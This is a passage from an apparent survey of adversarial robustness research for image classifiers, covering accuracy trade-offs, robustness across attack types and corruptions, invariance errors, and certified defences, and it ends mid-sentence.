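The ordinary classifier's labels keep the new network close to a solution that works well on ordinary images. In the linear setting, with unlimited unlabelled data, the team proved that the method never increases the ordinary error and makes the robust error equal to it. These are the CIFAR-10 results at a limit of 8/255, with 500,000 unlabelled images for robust self-training:

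| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Ordinary self-training with the same extra images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so the PGD version was still 4.6 points behind. By contrast, training on the worst of ten random rotations and small shifts of each image raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. Robustness to some changes therefore does not require a loss of ordinary accuracy.

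### Which classes lose most

An average can hide large differences between classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports these error rates for a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network:

| Class | Error on ordinary images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Average of all classes | 15.5% | 56.4% |
| Cat | 32.8% | 82.4% |

With ordinary training, errors on unaltered images were around 7%, give or take 5 points, so most of the gap between cats and cars came from training the network to resist attacks. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that the resistant network mislabels one in three unaltered images of cats.

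*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found gaps between classes across many datasets, network designs and training schedules, and attributed them partly to classes that share similar features. Cats and dogs are easy to confuse, much as the harmless requests that language models are most likely to refuse are those that resemble harmful ones. Weighting the weaker classes more heavily in training narrowed the gaps but lowered overall accuracy or robustness. Later methods, which *GF-Score* (2026) reviews, adjust the strength of the training attack for each class.

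### What hardened networks gain

Robust networks lose accuracy partly because they ignore faint patterns, but that can also be an advantage. Tsipras and colleagues plotted which pixels most affected each network's loss. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for robust ones they followed edges and other features a person would notice. When the team allowed much larger changes to the images than in training, attacks on robust networks often produced images that looked like another class, while attacks on ordinary networks produced what looked like noisy copies of the original.

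Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, tested whether such features help on altered images that no attacker has designed. They compared two versions of ResNet-50, a standard network design, on ImageNet photographs:

| Test images | Ordinary network | Hardened network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.84% | 71.52% |
| Textures replaced, outlines kept | 6.90% | 11.08% |
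| Colours reversed | 32.36% | 23.26% |

The hardened network relied more on shape and less on texture, so it did better when the textures changed. It also did better after repeated use of a filter that removes fine detail and leaves strong edges. But it no longer did better when a blur softened all the edges, and it did nine points worse when the colours were reversed.

Hardened networks can also be useful starting points for other tasks. Itazuri and colleagues combined ordinary and hardened ImageNet networks and adapted them to ten smaller datasets. Using the hardened features alongside the ordinary ones improved accuracy in some cases, particularly on low-resolution images, but this does not show that a hardened network alone is the better starting point.

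The resemblance to human vision also has limits. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) considered all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and estimated the number of independent directions in which those images vary. The estimate for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A set that extends in nearly every direction of image space has members close to any picture, so a small change to a picture can move it into the set.

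Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have fewer directions, but even the most robust had about 250. When Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and altered it until a network assigned it to a class with high confidence, the result usually still looked like noise. Only a few classes in the most robust networks, such as dogs and horses, produced recognizable pictures. Hardening had brought these networks closer to human perception, but they still assigned classes to a vast number of images that no person would classify that way.

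### What happens with more data and computing power

If limited data causes much of the cost, larger training runs should reduce it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million adjustable numbers on up to 100 million artificial images from generative models. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. For perfect artificial images, one formula is

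$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the size of the network and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that remains no matter how large N and D get.

The formulas showed that earlier record-holders had used networks too large for their training data. A network with 79 million adjustable numbers reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about a point more than the previous recipe reached with 267 million and the same computing budget. The team's largest run, trained with 300 million artificial images, reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. Both scores were well above those of the PGD-trained network of 2017, so most of the early loss of clean accuracy was avoidable, though the best ordinary networks still had nearly 100% clean accuracy.

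Progress since then has been slow. The highest robust accuracy in Bunzel's 2026 comparison is less than two percentage points above that record. Bartoldson and colleagues had predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited data and computing power. They estimated that matching human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

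To find out what causes the remaining errors, the team looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled its best network. Three of the researchers and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 tried to label them. The people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. If they had labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

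The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

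The human score came from three members of the research team, a small and hardly independent panel, and the attack targeted the network rather than the people. The score may match the predicted ceiling partly by luck, since the prediction extends the formulas far beyond any run the team carried out. But an attack on a strong network, within the usual limit, can sometimes produce a picture that people assign to another class, and these invalid images weaken an assumption behind the more optimistic theories. Raghunathan and colleagues had assumed that attacks leave the correct answer unchanged, and Yang and colleagues had found no CIFAR-10 image of another class within reach of the usual attack.

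In these cases the benchmark penalizes the network for an answer that most people would give. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training also create invalid images. A network that trains on them learns to keep its answer even when the object in the picture has changed, a fault known as excessive invariance.

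## 2019 to 2022: protection against one kind of change that weakens a model to another

Training a network to resist small changes to every pixel can reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. It may also make the network worse at handling fog, a slight rotation or a large change to a few pixels, even though none of these alters what the picture shows. The training can also cause excessive invariance, where the network misses real changes to the object. Researchers measured the last two effects between 2019 and 2022.

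### Two attacks that no classifier can withstand together

Tramèr and Boneh proved that protection against two kinds of attack can conflict. They used the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, with its one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and its 10,000 weak ones. Two attackers can then do the following:

- An ℓ∞ attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 can make the weak features look like those of the opposite class, but hardly moves the strong feature.
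- An ℓ1 attacker whose changes may add up to 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1. Reversing all the weak features would take a total of 600, which is far beyond this attacker's limit.

Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker alters an input of class +1 so that its weak features point to −1 while its strong feature still points to +1. The ℓ1 attacker can produce the same result from an input of class −1 by flipping its strong feature to +1 and leaving its weak features pointing to −1. No classifier can tell the two altered inputs apart, so one that labels the first correctly must mislabel the second, and vice versa.

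Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 to inputs of this kind. Let q be the probability that it answers +1 when the strong feature points to −1 and the weak features point to +1. The two classes are equally common, so

$$\text{accuracy under } \ell_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + 1 - q), \qquad \text{accuracy under } \ell_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(q + 1 - p)$$

These two figures add up to 100% for every classifier. One that uses only the strong feature scores 95% under the ℓ∞ attack and 5% under the ℓ1 attack. One that averages the weak features scores about 0.1% under the ℓ∞ attack and 99.9% under the ℓ1 attack. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 scores 50% on both, and no classifier has a higher average across the two attacks.

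Tramèr and Boneh proved a slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts. If the features form a grid, as pixels do, a shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. A classifier that ignores the positions where the strong feature could end up loses the only feature that ℓ∞ attacks cannot reverse.

The proof shows that a feature can be robust against one attacker and fragile against another, so there may be no single set of "robust features" for a model to learn in training. However, the task is much simpler than any real one, and the proof does not establish that the same is true of photographs.

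### Training on several attacks at once

An obvious remedy is to train on every kind of attack. (Combining two specialized networks is not a safe alternative, since the combination may resist neither attack.) Tramèr and Boneh computed one attack of each kind for every training image, then trained either on all of them or only on the one with the highest loss. These are the results on 1,000 MNIST test digits, with limits of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 10 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2:

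| Training attacks | Accuracy under ℓ∞ | Accuracy under ℓ1 | Accuracy under ℓ2 | Accuracy under the worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 only | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 only | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| The most harmful of the three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

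A network that matched each specialist on its own attack could have scored up to 71.8% in the last column. The networks trained on all the attacks reached only about 50%, still far better than any specialist.

Part of the shortfall came from the gradient masking described earlier. The first layer of the ℓ∞-trained network had learned to act as a set of thresholds, responding strongly only when a pixel's value passed 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are 0 or 1, so an ℓ∞ attack limited to 0.3 cannot push them across a threshold. ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks can change a single pixel by more than 0.3, which is enough to cross one. But the thresholds have no gradient until a pixel crosses them, so gradient-based attacks cannot use the gradient to find which pixels to change.

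As a result, the ℓ∞-trained network scored 78.1% under a gradient-based ℓ2 attack, higher than the 74.7% scored by the network trained against that attack. The ℓ∞-trained network scored 14.0% under an attack that does not use gradients. The networks trained on all three attacks learned the same thresholds.

On CIFAR-10, the conflict was milder. A network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks kept 71.0% accuracy under them, and one trained only against ℓ1 attacks kept 66.2%. A network trained against both kept 61.1% under the worse of the two, about five points below the weaker single-attack network. Training against ℓ1 alone also gave more protection against ℓ∞ attacks (53.4% accuracy) than training against ℓ∞ alone gave against ℓ1 attacks (16.4%). The networks trained against both classified all their training images correctly under attack, and Tramèr and Boneh suspected that they had memorized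 the images because they lacked features that resist both attacks.

A network trained against each of several attacks may still fail against a mixture of them. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who rotates and shifts the image by a fraction of the permitted amount, then uses the remaining fraction for pixel changes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.7% under the worse of the two separate attacks to 56.0% under the mixture, and on MNIST from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

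Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, improved the training attack. The earlier methods ran a complete search for each kind of change and compared only the end results. Maini and colleagues merged the searches into one:

1. From the current altered image, take one step of each kind (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1).
2. Pull each result back within its own limit.
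3. Keep the version with the highest loss, and repeat from there.

On CIFAR-10, with limits close to those in the opening section (0.03, 0.5 and 12), their network scored 47.0% under the worst of the three attacks, compared with 40.6% for the simpler methods. On MNIST it scored 58.4%, compared with at most 42.1% for the simpler methods. Tramèr and Boneh had reported about ten points more for the simpler methods on MNIST at the same limits, so the comparison depends on the details of training and attack. Better training had narrowed the gap between specialists and generalists, at least for attacks on the list.

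### Transfer between attacks on larger photographs

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues studied networks trained on only one kind of attack. They used full-size photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and five kinds of attack, each at several strengths, making 32 attacks in all. Three of the kinds were the usual ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. The fourth altered the numbers that describe an image in the JPEG file format. The fifth, an elastic attack, bent shapes by shifting neighbouring pixels slightly in the same direction.

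Training against strong elastic attacks generally raised accuracy under those attacks but lowered it under all other kinds. Compared with ℓ∞ training, training against ℓ2 attacks gave slightly lower accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but higher accuracy under every other kind.

Results like these depend on the attack strengths chosen. If one attack is tested only at mild settings and another only at severe ones, the second will seem more dangerous, whatever its kind. Kang and colleagues showed this by deliberately selecting uneven strengths from their own results, which made the ℓ1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they were. They therefore drew only conclusions that held across the whole range. Each of their attacks aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, so the networks' accuracy would be lower in the more usual test, where any error counts. The researchers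 were also unsure whether their search had found the worst elastic changes.

### Why hardened networks handle noise better than fog

Most image faults have no attacker behind them. A standard test called CIFAR-10-C applies 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and reduced contrast, at five levels of severity. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared several networks on it:

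| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Grainy noise (shot noise) | 67.7% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Changed contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Yin and colleagues explain this in terms of spatial frequency. An image is a sum of wave patterns, some varying slowly across the picture (low frequency) and others from one pixel to the next (high frequency). Fog and changes in contrast mostly affect low frequencies. Noise has a larger share of high frequencies than ordinary images do, and blur removes high frequencies. In their account, adversarial training teaches a network to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones, which protects it against noise and blur but makes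 low-frequency changes more harmful.

They tested the idea by adding patterns of a single frequency to images. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The hardened network was much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. When they added noise at only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the hardened one.

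A network without adversarial training showed a similar pattern when the team filtered high frequencies out of its input. It did better than an ordinary network on noise and blur, but its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 81.9% in fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% when the contrast changed. This supports the frequency account, because a preference for low frequencies was enough to reproduce the trade-off.

Training on low-frequency noise made a network less accurate in fog, although it should have helped if the account were complete. Yin and colleagues trained the network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. Its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though it had become more robust to low-frequency patterns added one at a time. The researchers suggested that high frequencies are easier for a network to ignore because natural images carry most of their content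 at low frequencies.

Frequency therefore explains the trade-off between noise and fog better than it predicts how a new kind of training will affect a model. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) also found, in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset and design as well as its training method.

The PGD changes that fooled the hardened network were also concentrated at low frequencies, while those that fooled the ordinary network were spread across all frequencies. This is one reason not to expect much from defences that only remove fine detail, such as compressing each image before classification.

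More varied training avoided much of the trade-off. AutoAugment applies a mixture of image transformations, which its designers chose to raise accuracy on ordinary images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast adjustments because the test includes similar changes. The network trained this way still did better than the ordinary one on every corruption except pixelation, and it was slightly more accurate on unaltered images. However, it did worse than the ordinary network at some frequencies.

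### Why studies of natural corruptions disagree

Researchers have found that adversarial training can either improve or worsen a model's performance on corrupted images. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ℓ∞ adversarial training could greatly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs, especially those with fog or changed contrast. MNIST networks hardened against attacks also did worse on corrupted digits. The paper contrasts these results with two earlier studies that found improvements, one of them on CIFAR-10-C.

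Much of the disagreement comes from the attack limit used in training. As Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, earlier studies had tested publicly available hardened networks without adjusting this limit. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at several ℓ∞ limits and measured average accuracy on the corrupted images:

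- With ordinary training, it was 74.5%.
- With adversarial training at 1/255, it was 82.7%.
- With adversarial training at the usual 8/255, it was 73.8%.

A larger limit lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which in turn lowers it on corrupted ones. The network most resistant to attack is therefore not the best choice for images taken in bad weather or with a poor camera. The benefit also depends on the dataset. It was small on 100 ImageNet classes, where the better of the networks trained on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks scored 48.4% on corrupted images and the ordinary network scored 47.5%.

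Even when a better limit raised a network's average accuracy across corruptions, its accuracy in fog and under changed contrast fell. Kireev and colleagues also found a form of narrowing in a simpler method, which adds random noise to the training images. When every training image had noise of the same strength, the network's loss was lowest near that strength and higher with either less or more noise. Adding noise to only half the images in each batch solved this problem and raised accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%. That was slightly better than the 83.4% from training on ℓ2 attacks, though the test corruptions include noise.

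Whether a network has improved can depend on the measure used. In the results of Yin and colleagues, adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted images, but the hardened network was 8% worse than the ordinary one on another common measure, mean corruption error. This measure divides the error on each type of corruption by the ordinary network's error before averaging. When brightness changed, the error rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, which counts as 2.6 times the original error. The error on grainy noise fell by more percentage points, from 32.3% to 17.3%, but this counts only as a reduction of about half.

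In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) tried to make the comparison fairer by adjusting each change until it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by ten percentage points. They used five datasets and six natural changes, including blur, a large dot covering part of the image and random elastic distortion. Adversarial training made the networks worse on the natural changes, sometimes doubling the ten-point loss. Training on images with elastic distortion, wave distortion or covered areas improved accuracy on most of the other changes, including the adversarial ones.

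A large attack limit cannot explain these losses, because the attacks were very weak. They took away ten points of accuracy, while an attack at the usual limit takes away nearly all of an ordinary network's accuracy. *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Gulshad and Smeulders, 2021) lists the average squared change to a CIFAR-10 image that produced the same drop: 0.02 for the attack, 54 for elastic distortion and 603 for wave distortion. The finding that natural training protects against attacks therefore applies only to very mild attacks. The studies also tested different changes, and Gulshad and colleagues mostly used datasets with many similar classes, such as species of birds.

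The two results on elastic changes are compatible for a similar reason. Kang and colleagues searched for the bends that harmed the network most, while Gulshad and colleagues chose mild bends at random. Training on the mild, random bends improved robustness to most other changes, but training on the strong, optimized ones reduced it.

### When the right answer changes

All of these tests assume that the correct label stays the same. An attacker can also exploit a network that fails to notice a real change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two kinds of adversarial example within a given distance of a correctly classified image:

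- In a sensitivity adversarial example, the network's answer changes although the correct answer has not. This is the usual kind.
- In an invariance adversarial example, the correct answer changes but the network's answer does not.

A network that gave every image the same answer would never be tricked into changing its answer, but it would miss a great many changes to images that alter the correct answer. Standard tests of robust accuracy detect only the first kind of failure, because they compare the network's answer with the label of the original image.

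The two errors conflict when distance is a poor guide to meaning. Take a picture of a handwritten 3 and two directions in which it can change. Moving part of the upper stroke turns it into a 5 once the change reaches size 2. Adding scattered specks leaves it a clear 3 even at size 5. A developer must choose one radius within which the network has to keep answering "3":

- With a radius of 2 or less, the training does not cover specks of size 4, so they may still fool the network.
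- With a radius of 5, the network must answer "3" to many pictures that now show a 5.
- With a radius of 3, both errors are possible. Specks of size 4 are outside the protected area, and a stroke moved by 2.5 is inside it.

The radius would have to be at least 5 to cover all the specks but no more than 2 to exclude the moved stroke, so no radius works for both. The same problem occurs in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple. They then added random noise of the same ℓ2 size to the original, and the noise was imperceptible.

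A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose that, by some measure, every picture of a digit is closer to all other pictures of that digit than to any picture of a different digit. A classifier could then label any picture correctly by finding the nearest match among ten labelled examples, one for each digit.

Some of the same researchers had described simpler cases a year earlier. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) considered a defence that rounds each MNIST pixel to black or white. The rounding can erase strokes that a person sees clearly, making a 1 and a 4 identical.

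Their second case was an artificial task with two spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other. The classifier had to tell which sphere a point was on but could see only 490 of the point's coordinates. It was still almost always right on random points. An attacker could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the hidden coordinates, and the classifier would still answer "inner". The attacker could also move a point along the outer sphere, shifting some of its distance from the centre into the hidden coordinates, and the classifier would wrongly switch to "inner". A tester who tried only one kind of attack would find errors only for points that started on one of the spheres.

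### Digits that people relabelled and networks did not

To find such errors in real networks, Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 randomly chosen MNIST test digits so that people might read them differently. They did not consult any network about which changes would fool it. One method changed as few pixels as possible:

1. Take the training images of other digits, and rotate, shift, slant and resize them slightly.
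2. Find the one closest to the test image.
3. Mark the pixels where the two differ substantially, and group them into connected regions.
4. Copy different combinations of these regions into the test image.
5. Use a generative model to choose the result that looks most like the new digit.

On average, the successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels. For ℓ∞ changes, the team chose a suitable target digit, such as a 7 or a 4 for an original 1, and moved every pixel towards it by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

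Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The team counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The automated method succeeded on 55% of the images with few changed pixels, 21% of those with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 and 37% of those with a limit of 0.4. The hand-made ℓ∞ changes succeeded on 26% of images at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. For the unaltered digits, everyone agreed on 98 of 100, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

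The team then checked how often networks gave the new label to the images that people had relabelled:

| Network | Few pixels changed | ℓ∞ limit 0.3 | ℓ∞ limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| PGD-trained, ℓ∞ limit 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD-trained, ℓ2 limit 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The ordinary network also missed many of the changes, but both hardened networks missed more. The 0% in the middle column is the only result for the hardened networks that comes from changes within the limit used in training. The others show a side effect outside that limit. The percentages at 0.3 are based on only about twenty images.

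Tramèr and colleagues also hardened a series of networks at different ℓ∞ limits, and those trained at higher limits agreed with people less often.

The team's most striking case was a certified network, whose developers had proved that 87% of its answers on the MNIST test set were correct and would stay the same under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels only about 60% of the time (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

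The proof was correct, and the network behaved accordingly. People had relabelled 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones. A network that never changed its answer would have agreed with them on roughly the remaining 63% and 12%, which are the figures the team measured. The low scores therefore reflect what the developers had proved more than anything particular to this network. They had proved the wrong property, because the original label was no longer correct for many images within the limit.

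### Whether the limit was to blame

A defender of the method could reply that 0.4 was too large a limit. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any MNIST digit into a uniform grey square, and 0.4 comes close to that. On this view, the problem will disappear if the developer chooses a limit small enough to keep every digit recognizable.

Tramèr and colleagues agree that researchers should choose limits more carefully. But they found that even networks trained at ℓ∞ limits below 0.1 agreed with people about the altered digits less often than an ordinary network did. The side effect also extended beyond the training limit, though the protection did not. A network trained at 0.2 classified only 6% of digits correctly under a PGD attack at 0.3, yet it was worse than an ordinary network at noticing real changes of that size.

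This counters the claim that a small limit does no harm, but not every certificate is misleading. If no change within the limit alters the correct answer, keeping the original answer is right throughout the protected area. In the two-direction example, the developer's problem is then that harmless changes outside that area may still fool the network.

The choice of dataset is another reason for doubt, since MNIST is small and its pixels are nearly all black or white. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only image dataset on which networks could be trained to resist large changes. They expected the same trade-off to appear on other datasets as training improved. Some researchers were already trying to make CIFAR-10 networks resist ℓ∞ changes of 32/255, four times the usual limit, and earlier experiments had shown that changes of this size can turn an image of one class into an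 image of another. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues later found on CIFAR-10 support the prediction, although at 8/255 they made up only about 7% of the test set, far less than in the MNIST experiment with changes of 0.4.

### Why ordinary test images miss the problem

The certified network was accurate on ordinary digits even though its predictions stayed the same after changes that people noticed. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the label in a tidy dataset but have little to do with what the label means. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a good clue that a digit is an 8. An ℓ∞ attack of 0.4 hardly affects this clue, so robustness training rewards a network for using it. The clue would be almost useless outside MNIST, because people write with pens of different thicknesses.

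They illustrated the point with another artificial task. The true label depends only on the sign of a first feature, which is +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, which is +1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the label in general but nearly always matches it in the cleaned-up data used for training and testing. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second feature therefore gets nearly perfect robust accuracy on the cleaned-up data. But when the attacker reverses the sign of the first feature, the true label changes and the classifier keeps its old answer.

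More varied training data can break such accidental links. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the MNIST digits during adversarial training, which made high robust accuracy harder to reach when the allowed changes were large. The resulting networks matched people's labels more often on the relabelled digits, but those trained against large ℓ∞ changes still did so less often than a network with no robustness training.

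## 2018 to 2026: what a robustness certificate guarantees and what it leaves out

A network that survives every attack in a test may still fail against a stronger one. From 2018 on, many researchers therefore tried to prove that no attack within a stated limit could succeed. Each such proof, called a certificate, has a radius r, the distance around an input within which the classifier's answer provably stays the same. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. It can underestimate robust accuracy but, unlike accuracy measured under attack, cannot overestimate it.

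Deciding exactly whether a ball contains an input with a different answer is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast for every large network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 neurons. Most practical methods are conservative, meaning that they either prove the answer is constant or reach no conclusion, sometimes even when no attack exists. The three main approaches are to bound the output of every layer, to limit how fast the network's output can change, and to take a vote over noisy copies of the input.

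### Bounding every layer's output

The simplest way to bound a network is interval bound propagation (IBP), which follows a range of values from layer to layer. An ℓ∞ limit gives each pixel a lowest and a highest possible value. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b, and its inputs lie within r of a centre μ. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets out, its outputs then lie within r′ of μ′, where

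$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

and |W| is W without its minus signs. Take a neuron that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The centre is 0.4 and the half-width is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the output lies between −0.1 and 0.9. Many networks then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the range becomes 0 to 0.9. At the last layer, the developer has a certificate if the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

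These ranges are often far too wide, because IBP ignores how neurons' outputs are related. If two neurons both output the same value x, between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −1 to 1. Convex relaxations keep track of many of these relationships. They enclose the bent ReLU curve between straight lines, express each neuron's bounds in terms of the neurons before it, and substitute backwards until the bounds depend only on the input.

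Certified training puts these bounds into the loss. It minimizes an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst change an attack has found. The network then has to be easy to bound as well as robust, which restricts what it can learn. According to Cohen and colleagues, one early method typically drove many of a network's weights to exactly zero.

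Tighter bounds should ease this restriction, but they often make training worse. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with several kinds of bound at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. They scored the tightness of each bound by how much it could certify on an ordinary network over a range of limits:

| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
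|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The team proved that a strictly tighter bound could never do worse if training always found the best weights. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so its lower score must come from training's failure to find those weights. Jovanović and colleagues found that some tight bounds jump as the weights change, and that others change erratically. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the jump with a single neuron. As one of the neuron's parameters falls towards 0, the computed lower bound also falls smoothly towards 0, then jumps to 1, and the gradient before the jump does not indicate that it is coming.

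Their remedy is to average the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out the jumps. With this change, a tight bound called DeepPoly certified 91.88% of images, up from 90.04%, while ordinary IBP training certified 91.23%. The improvement supports the explanation, but the advantage over IBP was less than a percentage point.

IBP remains the basis of the leading methods, most of which now combine it with adversarial attacks. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that progress had been slower than published results suggested. Each method has settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, and earlier papers had usually compared only one setting per method. When they searched the settings automatically, most methods improved and the differences between old and new ones shrank, especially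 when larger changes to the image were allowed. Networks trained this way are still far less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

A function has a Lipschitz constant of K if its output never changes by more than K times the distance its input moves. If the predicted class leads another class by a margin m, and this margin has a Lipschitz constant of K, no change to the input smaller than m/K can close the gap. This distance is the certified radius. For example, a margin of 0.6 and a constant of 2 give a radius of 0.3. When there are several other classes, the developer calculates a radius for each and uses the smallest.

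Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid constant for the whole network, but it is often too large to be useful. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a product of 1,024, even if the later layers shrink the differences that the earlier ones stretch. Developers therefore build the layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Each layer then has a constant of 1, and so does the product. Computing the certificate takes one pass through the network and involves no randomness.

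For years, networks of this type were small and inaccurate. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled one up to 2 billion parameters, using a method that takes less computation to keep the matrices orthogonal during training. On ImageNet, it reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. That certified accuracy was only half a percentage point above the best earlier model's, though the earlier model was trained with extra artificial images and LipNeXt was not. A version trained for a radius of 1 reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for the earlier model it was compared with.

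Results on small images are much better. The largest CIFAR-10 version, trained with artificial images, had 92.7% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

### Taking a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, because it uses only the classifier's answers. The developer makes many copies of an input and adds random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the original, or base, classifier gives most often. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that go to the winning class A, and p_B the share that go to the runner-up B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer is constant within the ℓ2 radius

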